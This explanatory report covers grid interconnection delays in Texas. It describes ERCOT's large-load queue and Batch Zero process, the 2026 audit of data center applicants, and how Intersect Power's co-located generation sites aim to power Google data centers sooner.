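# Grid Interconnection Bottlenecks and Intersect Power's Co-Located Data Centers

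## Why a new data center waits years for electricity

Grid interconnection is the process of connecting a power plant or a large electricity customer to the public transmission network. It involves engineering studies, a contract and often new lines or substations. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by Google, reports that a developer can build a data center in 18 to 24 months but now waits 3 to 7 years for a grid connection. The seven-year figure is based on a press report about Virginia, so a Texas project may not wait that long.

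Intersect Power develops wind, solar, battery and gas projects beside data centers, mainly in Texas, so that each data center and its power supply can start up together. Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect for $4.75 billion plus debt, TechInformed reported, and completed the purchase in March 2026.

### Units and institutions

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast electricity flows, and a megawatt-hour measures how much has flowed over time. A 500 MW data center running at full power uses 500 megawatt-hours every hour, or 12,000 a day. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid serving most of the state, reported 47,277 gigawatt-hours of generation in June 2026 (ERCOT, 2026). That averages about 66 GW over the month's 720 hours.

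Connection requests are stated in megawatts because wires and transformers have to carry the largest flow that ever reaches them, however brief. A power plant's megawatt rating is also its maximum output. A 500 MW solar farm produces nothing at night, so on its own it cannot supply a 500 MW data center with firm power, meaning power available at any hour.

Utilities own the wires and build the connections. A grid operator such as ERCOT directs the flow of power and plans the network. Regulators set the rules, including who pays. In Texas, the regulator is the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), which also oversees ERCOT and decides whether major lines go ahead. In most of the rest of the country, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) writes the rules for connecting generators, but it has no such authority within ERCOT.

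### Connecting a generator

A developer who wants to connect a power plant to the grid files a request and joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a grid operator or utility to study and approve them. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual survey of these queues, describes the steps that follow. Under a 2023 FERC reform, the developer must already control 90% of the site and put down a larger deposit than before. Engineers then model the grid with the new plant running and look for equipment that would overload. They identify network upgrades that would prevent this, such as a heavier line or another transformer, and assign the cost. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement and construction can begin.

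Most developers drop out along the way, which causes much of the delay. Suppose five plants share a $100 million upgrade at $20 million each. If two withdraw, the other three must pay about $33 million each, unless the smaller group no longer needs the upgrade. Engineers have to redo the study to find out, and the new bill may drive away a third developer. Late withdrawals do the most damage, and they are common. Among the 2024 withdrawals whose stage Rand and colleagues could identify, more than a third came during or after the final engineering study. FERC's reform tries to limit this problem by studying projects in clusters and giving priority to those that are ready to build. Many operators used to study requests one at a time, in order of arrival.

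Plants still wait after signing a connection agreement. The median time from agreement to operation was 35 months for plants that began operating in 2024, up from 11 months for those finished in 2007. Rand and colleagues had these dates for only 1,161 projects. They attribute the especially long delays in California largely to causes outside the connection process, such as permits, finding a buyer for the power and waiting for someone else's transmission line.

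### Connecting a large customer

A data center goes through a separate process, in which engineers check whether enough power can reach the site, rather than whether the grid can carry power away from it, as they do for a generator. The check includes the hottest afternoon of the year with a major line or plant out of service. In many regions the utility must also show that there are enough power plants to cover the new demand.

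Large electricity customers and generator developers also pay for grid upgrades differently. According to *Powering Data Centers* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the utility usually pays for a customer's upgrades at the start and recovers the cost through its transmission charges. The customer may have to post security, which it typically gets back once power flows. A generator developer generally pays for the upgrades its plant makes necessary. In Texas, under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposal for Adoption of Amendments to 16 TAC §25.195*, grid customers as a whole cover the cost of connecting a new plant up to an allowance, and the developer pays only the excess. For plants connecting after 2025, the allowance starts at $14 million for lines of up to 138 kilovolts (kV) and $22.5 million for higher voltages.

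If a utility builds a substation for a data center that never opens, everyone else on the grid pays for it. Texas now has a law aimed at this problem, covering "large loads", customers of roughly 75 MW and up. According to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, these customers must have control of the site, pay a study fee of at least $100,000, provide security for each megawatt requested, and disclose any substantially similar request. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) added the aim that large customers should contribute to the utility's connection costs. The rules it adopted in September 2026 dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and allowed more time to reach full power, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*.

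Orrick notes that studies for a customer alone are often shorter than those for new generation. In Texas, the volume of requests has reduced that advantage. Until June 2026, ERCOT studied large loads one by one, which officials had come to see as "lengthy and repetitive", according to Utility Dive. The PUCT then approved studying them in batches. In August, with 474 GW in the queue, the governor ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audited the queue.

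### What the queue figures measure

At the end of 2025, developers had 2,061 GW of generation and storage waiting to connect to the U.S. grid, according to Berkeley Lab's newest *Queued Up* figures, which the American Public Power Association summarized. The total was down 10% in a year and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, but it was still about one and a half times the combined capacity of all the country's power plants. The median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years, and the median time from request to operation was more than five.

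Most of the generating capacity that enters the queue is never built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had withdrawn. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management* reports a higher completion rate, about 19%, when counting projects instead of capacity, which suggests that smaller projects are more likely to be built. Even among projects with signed agreements, more than 40% have historically withdrawn.

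Besides a place in the queue, a power plant needs land, permits, equipment, financing and a buyer for its electricity, and a project can fail without any one of them. A developer may also apply before knowing whether a site makes sense, because developers learn the cost of the grid upgrades from the interconnection study.

The total also changes when grid operators change their rules. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, had 424 GW in its active queue in 2023 and 31 GW in June 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). It had closed the queue to new requests in 2022 to work through the backlog, and it tightened its entry conditions. When it began studying requests again, more than 200 GW of new projects qualified for the first round. These figures don't predict how much capacity will be built in PJM's region.

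The waiting times cover only completed projects in regions that publish dates, and they reflect requests made years earlier. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Berkeley Lab's data partner Interconnection.fyi, gives a median of 4.8 years for plants that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. Most of those plants entered the queue around 2021, before the federal reform, so the drop is weak evidence that new requests now move faster. *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform* (Howland, 2026) reports that the industry group Advanced Energy United had found no sign of faster processing as of June 2026.

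### The shortage of lines

Faster studies would help, but they don't add transmission capacity. If the lines around a site are full, even a perfectly run queue would only let the developer find out sooner. New transmission lines often take 7 to 10 years from planning to operation, longer than a data center or a solar farm takes to build.

The problem is clear in the Texas Panhandle, the high plains at the top of the state, which has abundant wind and sun but few people and few high-voltage lines leading out. ERCOT monitors those lines as a group called the Panhandle Interface. When the group reaches its limit, ERCOT has to hold back cheap wind and solar power inside the area and call on more expensive plants elsewhere. The usual measure of such a bottleneck is congestion rent, roughly the price difference across it multiplied by the power flowing through. ERCOT's *Report on Existing and Potential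 Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025) projected congestion rent on the Panhandle Interface of $19 million in 2027 and $72 million in 2030. Congestion rent on the larger West Texas Export Interface had already reached $127 million in the year to September 2025. Texas has also been retiring old coal and gas plants that stood closer to the big cities, so the distance between power plants and the people who use their electricity is growing.

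ERCOT ran its projections twice, once with only the large customers that had signed a connection agreement and once adding those that a utility officer had vouched for in a letter. Adding the extra customers cut the projected 2030 congestion on West Texas exports from $209 million to $147 million, probably because more demand in the west leaves less surplus to ship east. The same change raised congestion on the Panhandle Interface from $45 million to $72 million. ERCOT gives no reason, but most of the extra demand may lie outside the Panhandle and draw more power over the same few lines. New demand relieves a bottleneck only if it is on the side where the power is generated, which is part of the appeal of such places to a developer like Intersect.

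Texas is also building higher-voltage transmission lines to relieve the bottleneck. In April 2025 the PUCT approved the state's first 765 kV lines. The largest lines in ERCOT had been 345 kV for over 60 years. Higher voltage lets a line carry far more power over long distances with smaller losses. The three routes run from central Texas to the Permian Basin, the oil region in the west, and ERCOT expects them in service in 2031, seven years after it filed the plan. The estimated cost was 22% above that of the lower-voltage alternative, according to Focus Daily News' *PUCT Approves Plan for the First Extra High Voltage Transmission Lines*.

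In December 2025, ERCOT's board endorsed the next large piece, the Eastern Backbone. Hobbs (2025), in *Recommendation Regarding AEP Texas, CPS Energy, Oncor and CNP Texas 765-kV STEP*, estimated that it would cost $9.384 billion for about 1,109 miles of line, due between 2030 and 2032. Hobbs warned that the completion date could change because the utilities still needed licenses and land. Demand has since outgrown the original plan. In ERCOT's *LCRA TSC and CEHE Euclid 765-kV Substation and Transmission Line Addition* (2026), staff asked the board to endorse another substation and line that would bring roughly 2,500 MW more into central Texas, enough for five 500 MW data centers.

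The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank critical of the spending, estimates that the three Permian lines will cost $9 billion. It expects yearly transmission costs in ERCOT to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to more than $13 billion by 2034. ERCOT points out that transmission cost per megawatt-hour, adjusted for inflation, has fallen slightly over the past decade because Texans use more electricity. That will continue only if the new demand arrives. The Permian lines end well south of the Panhandle, and ERCOT expects congestion in the Panhandle to rise, which suggests that the region's power exports will stay constrained until at least 2030.

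### Why Texas connects generators faster

Texas nevertheless connects power plants more quickly than most of the country because it postpones dealing with transmission limits. Under ERCOT's "connect and manage" approach, a new generator can connect once its local equipment is ready, without waiting for upgrades deep in the network. When the lines fill up, ERCOT orders the generator to reduce output, which is called curtailment. The owner accepts the risk of selling less electricity in exchange for an earlier start.

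Rand and colleagues found that, for requests since 2010, ERCOT took about 23 months on average to get from application to agreement. Other grids offer a nominally similar service, in which the generator accepts curtailment, but it took them 35 months, compared with 36 months for full firm service. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, arguing for a bill that would spread the Texas approach, blames operators elsewhere for imposing much the same studies and upgrade costs on both services. It also notes that Texas added about 43 GW of generation between 2020 and 2024, while PJM, a grid twice the size, added 18 GW. Connect and manage doesn't explain the whole gap, because Texas also has better sun and wind than most of PJM's territory.

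None of this gets a data center connected sooner. ERCOT can connect a wind farm before the lines are ready because turning it down costs its owner some revenue but doesn't cut off anyone's power, as long as other plants can make up the difference. A data center's operator normally wants firm power. If the lines into the area are already full at peak hours, curtailing generators at the other end won't supply the data center with more power. Either the utility has to strengthen those lines, someone has to generate power on the data center's side of the bottleneck, or the operator has to agree to use less when the grid is short of power.

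## Load forecasts and the queue for large loads in Texas

Before ERCOT can decide which lines to strengthen, it has to judge how much of the demand requested by developers will materialize. In June 2026 it was tracking about 438 GW of requests from large loads, nearly 89% of it for data centers, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). ERCOT's record peak demand was 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. At the end of July, ERCOT (2026) told the state Senate that requests had reached 474 GW, 5.5 times that record.

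The total was just over 233 GW in December 2025, Utility Dive reported, so it doubled in about half a year. ERCOT received 198 new requests in the first three months of 2026 (Billo 2026, *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*), nearly as many as in all of 2025. Filing a request is much easier than building a data center, so the queue can grow far faster than the industry.

### From a request to a running data center

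A request is an application that states a site, a peak demand and a start date. A signed contract is firmer because the customer has accepted a schedule and a share of the costs, but the data center may still open late, use less power than planned or never open. A forecast is an estimate of total demand in a future year, and it may include all, some or none of the requests and contracts.

ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) sorts projects by stage, from those with no studies submitted to those ERCOT has observed running. For the running projects, ERCOT adds up the highest demand each site has reached. The sites reached those peaks at different times, so the sum somewhat overstates how much power they draw at once.

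By March 2026, ERCOT had approved about 9.0 GW of large loads to energize (start taking power) and had observed 3.9 GW in operation. These figures come from lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent tally of ERCOT's slides. The load in operation was less than 1% of the queue, but that percentage is not a reliable indicator of how much developers will eventually build, because most of the requests are recent and many have start dates years away.

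### How the forecast became inflated

ERCOT depends on utilities for information about new large loads because the utilities deal with the applicants. Each utility reports the demand it expects in its area, including demand from customers with signed agreements and from others that a company officer has vouched for. ERCOT adds these reports to its own projection for homes, businesses and existing industry.

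The same data center can be counted several times in the queue. A developer that wants to build one 500 MW data center might apply at four sites, planning to keep whichever gets power first. This adds 2,000 MW to the queue, although at most 500 MW will ever run. If the sites are in different utilities' territories, no single utility can see the duplication. Other developers apply without a tenant, hoping to sell a site with a grid connection to a technology company. Even a serious developer has reason to request the most power it might someday need, since asking for more later could mean another study.

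ERCOT's preliminary forecast of April 2026 put peak demand at 367.8 GW in 2032, with more than 250 GW of it from large loads, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. ERCOT itself disputed the result. To reach that level, Texas would have to add demand equal to more than three times its record peak in six years and build the power plants to supply it.

ERCOT can correct the raw total by assuming later start dates and scaling requests down to match what earlier projects actually used, as it did for its 2025 forecast. These adjustments rely on a short history of mostly smaller projects. For the next forecast, ERCOT wants to wait until it has verified which large loads are far enough along to count as base load in Batch Zero, its first joint study of large-load requests. ERCOT (2026) told the PUCT in August that using verified projects would be more accurate than the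 alternatives.

### Evidence of real growth

Even a heavily discounted queue leaves a lot of new demand. CenterPoint, the Houston-area utility, expects its load to grow 50% by the end of 2029, and about 14 GW of its large-load requests probably qualify for Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). AEP Texas, another utility, reports 41 GW under contract by its own criteria, which is nearly half of ERCOT's record peak (Data Center Frontier, *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*). Both companies earn a regulated return on the wires they build, which gives them a reason to present high growth to investors.

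The projects closest to starting are better evidence of future demand than the full queue. In August, 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines had finished every step except ERCOT's final approval to energize, and they expected to reach a combined 6.6 GW over five years. ERCOT listed another 23 large loads, totaling about 8.8 GW, that could start in the first half of 2027. The two groups total roughly 15 GW, which is 3% of the queue and 18% of the record peak.

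If ERCOT plans for too much demand, utilities build lines and substations that stand partly idle, and other customers pay for them. Investors bear more of the risk of surplus power plants, because generators in ERCOT compete to sell their output and have no guaranteed return. If ERCOT plans for too little demand, data centers wait for lines that take years to build. If demand also exceeds generation, prices rise, and in the worst hours ERCOT has to order power cuts. Utilities can't wait to see which data centers open, because a line takes longer to build than a data center.

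### Making requests more costly

Texas therefore tries to discourage speculative requests before they shape its plans. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, established the entry conditions for large loads described earlier. The $100,000 minimum study fee is trivial compared with the cost of a data center, so it mainly deters the most casual applicants. The financial security requirement ties up more money because it grows with the size of the request. Developers must also disclose similar requests, which helps utilities and ERCOT find duplicates but doesn't stop developers from filing them.

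Batch Zero was already under way, with its own entry criteria, when the PUCT adopted its general rule under the law in September 2026. ERCOT had based the criteria on the PUCT's draft standards, and in April ERCOT (2026) still planned to keep the proposed version while it waited for guidance. The PUCT approved these criteria on June 18, so they bind applicants even where the general rule later changed. The general rule governs the interconnection agreements that developers will sign after the study. ERCOT still has to propose a permanent process for later batches.

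### Why one-by-one studies failed

Until Batch Zero, the local utility studied each large load separately and sent the results to ERCOT for approval. ABC13 reports that the system was built for a queue of 40 to 50 projects. ERCOT received 225 requests in 2025.

The studies were not only numerous but also dependent on one another, because projects in the same area use the same lines. Suppose two developers each want 500 MW from a part of the grid with 600 MW to spare. Engineers studying either project alone would find enough capacity, but the grid can't serve both. Once the first developer commits, engineers have to redo the second project's study, and if the first developer then withdraws, they may have to redo it again. If the projects fall under different utilities, the utilities also have to coordinate their models. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) attributes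 the long waits to repeated restudies, coordination between utilities, and the growing backlog.

### Who gets into Batch Zero

Batch Zero replaces these separate studies with a single model of the whole ERCOT grid. ERCOT first sorts large loads into three groups.

The first is base load, which ERCOT treats as demand the grid must already serve. It includes data centers that are running, those that had qualified for ERCOT's final stability check by May 1, 2026, and those that helped justify the new Permian Basin lines. An unbuilt project can also qualify if it has complete, valid studies, controls its site, has covered its direct connection costs and has posted any security required for wider grid upgrades. Its developer must also show commitment in one of two ways. One way is to show that it has ordered all equipment with a lead time of 18 months or more, has told the utility to start building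 the connection, and either is the end user or has signed one for at least five years. The other is to show that it has local approvals and binding construction contracts. A separate route covers some projects that plan to share an existing power plant's connection.

These projects keep the capacity that earlier studies found for them, which makes an old, completed study valuable. For most unbuilt base loads, ERCOT counts the lower of the demand in the connection agreement and the demand that the earlier study found the grid could serve, which may be less than the developer requested.

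Studied load is for less advanced projects. The developer needs at least one major study that ERCOT has approved, or equivalent earlier work, and at least an option to buy or lease the land. It must also post security of $50,000 per megawatt, which comes to $25 million for a 500 MW data center. A parent company with an investment-grade credit rating can guarantee that sum, so a developer owned by a company like Alphabet does not need to put up cash. Studied loads cannot start before January 2028.

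Excluded loads have to wait for a later batch and cannot connect to the grid in the meantime. Applications for Batch 1, the next batch, open in summer 2027.

One site can fall into more than one group. The data center company Core Scientific said its Pecos site had received conditional approval for 300 MW of existing load and 300 MW of studied load, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*. The 431 MW planned at its Hunt site qualified conditionally as base load because the project was far enough along.

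### How ERCOT divides the capacity

ERCOT then works out how much power the grid can reliably deliver to each studied load in each year from 2028 to 2032. It analyzes 2028, 2030 and 2032 in full, and 2029 and 2031 in less detail. The amount depends on which upgrades the utilities can finish by each year and on location, since two identical data centers may rely on lines with very different spare capacity.

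A project's allocation cannot fall from one year to the next. If the grid could serve less in a later year, ERCOT lowers the earlier allocation to match. Most projects also face a minimum of 100 MW, and ERCOT rounds anything smaller down to zero. For a hypothetical developer that asks for 500 MW from 2028, the two rules would work like this:

| Year | Demand the grid could serve | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
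| 2028 | 60 MW | 0 MW |
| 2029 | 180 MW | 150 MW |
| 2030 | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| 2031 | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| 2032 | 500 MW | 500 MW |

The developer could open part of its data center in 2029 and expand as the utilities finish upgrades. The old process also allowed a utility to schedule a load to grow in steps, but Batch Zero sets the steps for all the studied projects together, so ERCOT doesn't promise the same spare capacity twice.

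### Accepting curtailment or bringing generation

Developers of studied loads had two ways to request more power sooner and had to choose one by July 10, 2026. Both options waive the 100 MW minimum.

The first is to become a provisional controllable load resource (PCLR), a large load that connects before the upgrades are finished and lets ERCOT curtail its use. In the example above, an ordinary data center would get nothing in 2028. As a PCLR, it could connect with a maximum of 500 MW, provided it could drop to 60 MW whenever ERCOT told it to. The usefulness of this option depends on how often the local lines are full. A few hours of cuts a year might matter little to the operator, but long or frequent cuts would leave expensive chips idle unless the data center had another source of power. ERCOT also has to finish the software for PCLRs, which in June it expected to take 8 to 12 months.

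The second option is for a data center that shares its grid connection with its own power plant. ERCOT calls this arrangement a withdrawal-limited private use network because ERCOT caps how much power the site may take from the grid. To set the cap, ERCOT models the site with its generators off and finds how much demand the grid could serve. The data center's allocation is the cap plus the generators' rated output, up to the amount requested. With a 60 MW cap and 300 MW of generation, the data center in the example could run at 360 MW in 2028.

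ERCOT may still allow less, because it also limits the data center to 90% of the demand at which the grid would become unstable if all the site's generators were off. If the local grid would become unstable at 350 MW, the limit is 315 MW, however much generation the site has. The cap on grid power also applies at every hour. A solar farm counts at its full rating in the allocation but produces nothing at night, when the data center would need batteries, gas generation or a large cut in its own use to stay under the cap.

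A new generator could qualify for this option only if its developer had filed a complete request for a full interconnection study by July 10, so on-site generation did not let a project skip the generator queue. According to ERCOT, a site with no grid connection generally falls outside its process, although the site may have to register with the PUCT.

### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, before ERCOT had classified the projects, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the PUCT and ERCOT to audit every data center in the interconnection process. Developers had to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community or risk losing access to the grid, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped giving new data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to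 energize. The pause held back the 17 projects that needed only this last approval. Data centers under 75 MW and other kinds of large loads could still connect.

The audit has two parts. ERCOT is checking whether Batch Zero applicants meet the entry criteria by requesting documents and inspecting some of the sites due to start before April 2027. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* puts their number at about 300. ERCOT is also surveying data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 MW or more about their effects on the state and nearby communities. That survey covers more than 400 data centers, according to Weber's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026).

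Many applicants were not ready for technical review. By August 20, ERCOT had checked 290 of the computer models that developers must submit to show how their data centers will behave during grid disturbances, and only about 18% were acceptable at first. Developers had 24 days to fix a faulty model or lose their place in Batch Zero. Some of the faulty models may belong to serious projects whose engineers submitted poor data, so the failure rate doesn't measure how much of the queue is speculative.

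ERCOT missed its August 7 deadline for classifying the projects. It sent utilities provisional results on September 3 (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026), but a project can still lose its place if it fails verification. The delay also postponed ERCOT's long-term load forecast, and with it the assessment of whether Texas will have enough power.

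As of December 5, the audit's findings were not yet due, and ERCOT planned to file a report on each part on December 10, before the PUCT's December 17 meeting. In mid-November, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page still described verification as a required step before final classification.

In August ERCOT kept April 9, 2027 as the deadline for the Batch Zero study results, but said it didn't yet know whether the audit would delay them. Developers who don't sign interconnection agreements within a limited time after the results come out will lose their allocations and have to enter a later batch. ERCOT will then rerun the study with the remaining projects and decide which lines and substations to recommend in its transmission plan. In June it expected to publish the plan in fall 2027, which would leave little time to build anything substantial before January 2028, when the first studied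 loads may start.

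## How Intersect's co-located sites are meant to get power sooner

The Batch Zero schedule matters less for a data center that needs less from the grid. Developers have four main ways to power a data center, such as one with a constant demand of 1 GW, and each requires a different grid connection.

Data center companies usually contract with a distant power plant and draw their power from the grid. Microsoft, for example, signed a 20-year, $16 billion contract with Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, according to Latitude Media. Such a contract can pay for new generation, but the data center still needs a 1 GW grid connection, the plant needs its own connection, and the transmission lines between them need spare capacity.

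A co-located data center with a full grid connection sits beside a power plant but can still draw its full 1 GW from the grid. Most of the time, less power travels over long lines. But engineers have to plan for the hour when the plant produces nothing, so the data center may need the same grid upgrades as one without a plant next door.

An operator with behind-the-meter supply and a limited grid connection accepts a cap on grid power or agrees to curtailment. If a 1,000 MW site has a 300 MW cap, on-site sources must cover the other 700 MW at every hour. Google's Goodnight campus in the Panhandle, which Crusoe developed, has a variant of this arrangement. According to *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026), ERCOT can curtail the campus's 525 MW of approved grid load, which Google offsets financially against a separately owned wind farm.

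The operator of a fully off-grid data center has to own enough spare equipment to keep it running through every breakdown and period of low wind. In March 2026 Microsoft signed a letter of intent for nearly 1.4 GW from an off-grid gas plant in West Virginia.

### Kimber's argument

Sheldon Kimber, who founded Intersect in 2016 and still leads it, was urging large electricity users to move to where the energy is before AI companies showed much interest. He reasons that new transmission lines will not arrive in time. In *Decarbonization, Digitalization, and Electrification*, he predicts that even the most hopeful plans would leave too little capacity. In a podcast interview retold in *How Intersect Bypassed the Broken Grid to Build Gigawatt-Scale AI Infrastructure*, he blames states, federal agencies and regional grid operators for refusing to cooperate. That explanation fits Texas poorly,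 since one state commission oversees ERCOT and has already approved the 765 kV lines. His point about timing still holds there, because those lines are due in 2031 and a data center takes about two years to build.

Kimber concludes that large power users should go where wind, sun and natural gas are plentiful, but acknowledges that remote sites need new fiber networks and trained workers, and that customers have been reluctant to leave hubs such as Northern Virginia. Intersect (2026) announced that Google is setting up an 800-acre residential camp for up to 3,500 construction workers at the Meitner Energy Center, Intersect's site near Pampa in the Panhandle.

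Intersect's plan also relies on wind, solar and batteries being the quickest power sources to build. Kimber told Latitude Media in early 2025 that renewables would stay the fastest option for at least five or six years. A new combined-cycle gas plant, which uses a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, would take about that long to build. Batteries arrive in shipping containers, and developers can install them in stages.

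Kimber proposes using the grid or small gas units when renewables fall short. The units would be either piston engines or turbines adapted from jet engines, which use more fuel per megawatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant. Kimber's figure for the engines, 12 million British thermal units of gas per megawatt-hour, implies an efficiency of about 28%. The inefficiency matters less if the units run only a fifth of the time, and when one breaks down, the others keep running. Kimber puts power from nuclear and large gas plants at $120 to $150 per megawatt-hour and says Intersect's mix costs much less, but gives no figure for the mix.

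On-site power is also supposed to make a data center easier for a grid operator to accept. Kimber points out that most regions have spare energy in most hours and run short only at peaks. If batteries and gas units supply the data center during those peaks, the utility needs fewer new lines and power plants to serve it. ERCOT's Batch Zero rules partly reflect this reasoning by letting on-site generation raise a data center's allocation.

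### Supplying a constant 1 GW

If a developer builds 1 GW of wind and 1 GW of solar beside a data center that constantly uses 1 GW, the wind and solar could plausibly average 45% and 28% of their rated output in the Panhandle. Together they would produce 730 MW on average, or 73% of what the data center uses. Much of that power would come when the data center couldn't use it, because output would be close to 2 GW on a windy afternoon and almost nothing on a still night.

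Kimber told Latitude Media that wind, solar and batteries alone could power a Panhandle site for 75 to 80% of the hours in a year. The essay gives 60 to 70% for favorable regions, apparently before adding batteries. Neither figure comes with an hour-by-hour model. Reaching 75 to 80% would probably take well over 2 GW of wind and solar, and the data center would still need another power source for 1,752 to 2,190 hours a year.

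Batteries can't fill most of that gap. A 3 GWh battery carries the full load for three hours. Over a still, 14-hour winter night, the data center uses 14 GWh, 11 GWh more than the battery holds. If the wind farm keeps producing 300 MW, the battery has to supply only 700 MW, but it still runs out after a little over four hours. After a calm, overcast day, it may start the next night empty. The developer therefore needs nearly 1 GW of other supply, which sits idle for most of the year.

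If the grid is the backup, the data center needs nearly a 1 GW connection, about as large as if it had no generation. It would also draw the most grid power in calm weather, when other wind farms in the region are producing little too. On-site gas allows a small connection or none. The schedule then depends on getting the gas units and their permits, and Texas stopped issuing those permits to data centers for almost two months in the fall of 2026, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026).

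### Why delay costs more than power

Kimber's rough budget for a 1 GW site is $5 to $6 billion for power, $10 billion for the finished data center building and $30 billion for chips. Power is about an eighth of the total. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, they lose $6 billion a year, or $500 million a month, whether or not they are running. An owner who overpaid by $2.5 billion for on-site power would recover the extra cost by opening five months earlier.

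That calculation assumes the chips are sitting in an unpowered building. An owner who expects the delay can postpone buying the chips or install them elsewhere, and then loses only the profit the site would have earned. Even so, the gap between the two budgets is large enough that getting power sooner can be worth a considerable premium.

Kimber also concluded from these figures that no operator would ever slow a data center because electricity was too expensive. But operators do sometimes agree to use less power to help the grid. Google has contracts with utilities covering 1 GW of demand that it can reduce or shift when the grid is strained, according to Power Magazine's June 2026 report on the Meitner project.

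### From hydrogen to data centers

Intersect first planned to sell its on-site power to hydrogen producers, who would use it to run electrolyzers, machines that split water. Meitner was its first such project. St. John's *Intersect Power to build $837M worth of grid batteries in Texas* describes the plan for wind and solar farms to supply 400 MW of electrolyzers and send any surplus to the grid. Kimber expected federal subsidies to make hydrogen producers the first big customers for such sites, but that demand didn't appear, and AI companies wanted the same combination of land and energy.

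In June 2025 Intersect and the local transmission company, Cross Texas Transmission, amended Meitner's grid agreements to include an 840 MW data center load behind the meter. The wind and solar farms will feed a shared substation that supplies the data center directly and exports the surplus over a new line of about 14 miles, according to New Project Media's *Intersect Power pursuing 840 MW data center conversion*. The data center's load is more than twice that of the electrolyzer it replaces. An electrolyzer can slow down when the wind drops, but a data center is much harder to interrupt, which may be why the plan includes on-site gas.

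Intersect made the same change in 2025 at Hereford, another Panhandle site. When a reporter for The Information visited in January 2026, solar panel frames were still stacked in a yard, but Intersect had already secured a 1 GW grid connection. The Information says the connection would let the site either take power from the grid or supply it. Three gas pipelines run nearby.

### What the 840 MW figures measure

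Accounts of both Meitner and Intersect's Quantum project in Haskell County, north of Abilene, use the figure 840 MW, but for different things. Intersect's *Quantum* page lists 840 MW of solar panels and 640 MW of solar power. The larger number is probably the panels' direct-current rating. Solar farms convert direct current to the alternating current that the grid uses, and developers often install more panels than the converters can handle at once. Intersect's Lumina project has almost the same ratio, with 828 MW of panels and 640 MW of output (Intersect Power, 2024).

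Sources differ on Meitner's generating capacity. A FERC register lists 340 MW of solar and 460 MW of wind, which match the hydrogen plan. ERCOT queue data in InfraSure's *Meitner Solar (ERCOT-25INR0080)* and *Meitner Wind (ERCOT-26INR0113)* give 703 MW of solar and 709 MW of wind, although the wind page also lists 836.5 MW.

| Site | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum | 840 MW | Solar panels, probably in direct current |
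| Quantum | 640 MW | Solar output |
| Quantum | 1.3 GWh | Battery storage |
| Meitner | 840 MW | Planned data center demand |
| Meitner | 800 MW | Wind and solar in FERC's register |
| Meitner | 1,412 MW | Wind and solar in the ERCOT queue |

The difference affects whether Google can keep its promise that clean energy will supply most of Meitner's power from the first day. At the output rates assumed above, 800 MW of wind and solar would average about 300 MW, or 36% of an 840 MW demand. The larger farms would average about 516 MW, or 61%, before subtracting any surplus that the batteries can't store. Google could keep the promise with the larger farms, or with a data center that at first uses well under 840 MW.

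### Do the sites bypass the queue?

Good (2026), reporting on the acquisition for S&P Global, writes that bringing your own power "eliminates" the bottlenecks of the interconnection queue. According to the article based on Kimber's podcast interview, Intersect's data centers "never connect to the utility grid", but the same article also describes Intersect starting each project by spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on land options and queue applications, partly to hold a place in line.

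Kimber told Latitude Media that Intersect's two large Panhandle sites could run without the grid, but that they have both gas and grid connections and many customers still want the grid as insurance. Google described its partnership with Intersect as "grid-connected" from the start, in Porat (2024), *A new approach to data center and clean energy growth*.

Quantum's published plans include solar and batteries but no gas. At 28% of its rated output, the solar farm averages about 180 MW, and a full battery could supply 100 MW for 13 hours. A data center of several hundred megawatts would have to take most of its electricity from the grid, so Haskell looks closer to co-location with a full grid connection than to an off-grid site.

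Intersect signed contracts to connect Meitner's solar and wind farms to the grid before the Google partnership of December 2024. It requested the solar farm's connection in August 2022. Cross Texas Transmission's *Informational Filing of ERCOT Interconnection Agreements* (2024) includes the resulting contract, signed on January 31, 2024. Intersect requested the wind farm's connection in July 2023, and a second filing by Cross Texas Transmission shows that contract was signed on April 19, 2024. The wind farm will use the solar farm's switchyard and line, which may help explain why its contract took only nine months.

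These contracts are for connecting generators. The right to export power doesn't automatically include the right to draw the same amount, because ERCOT studies large loads separately.

### The head start and the design

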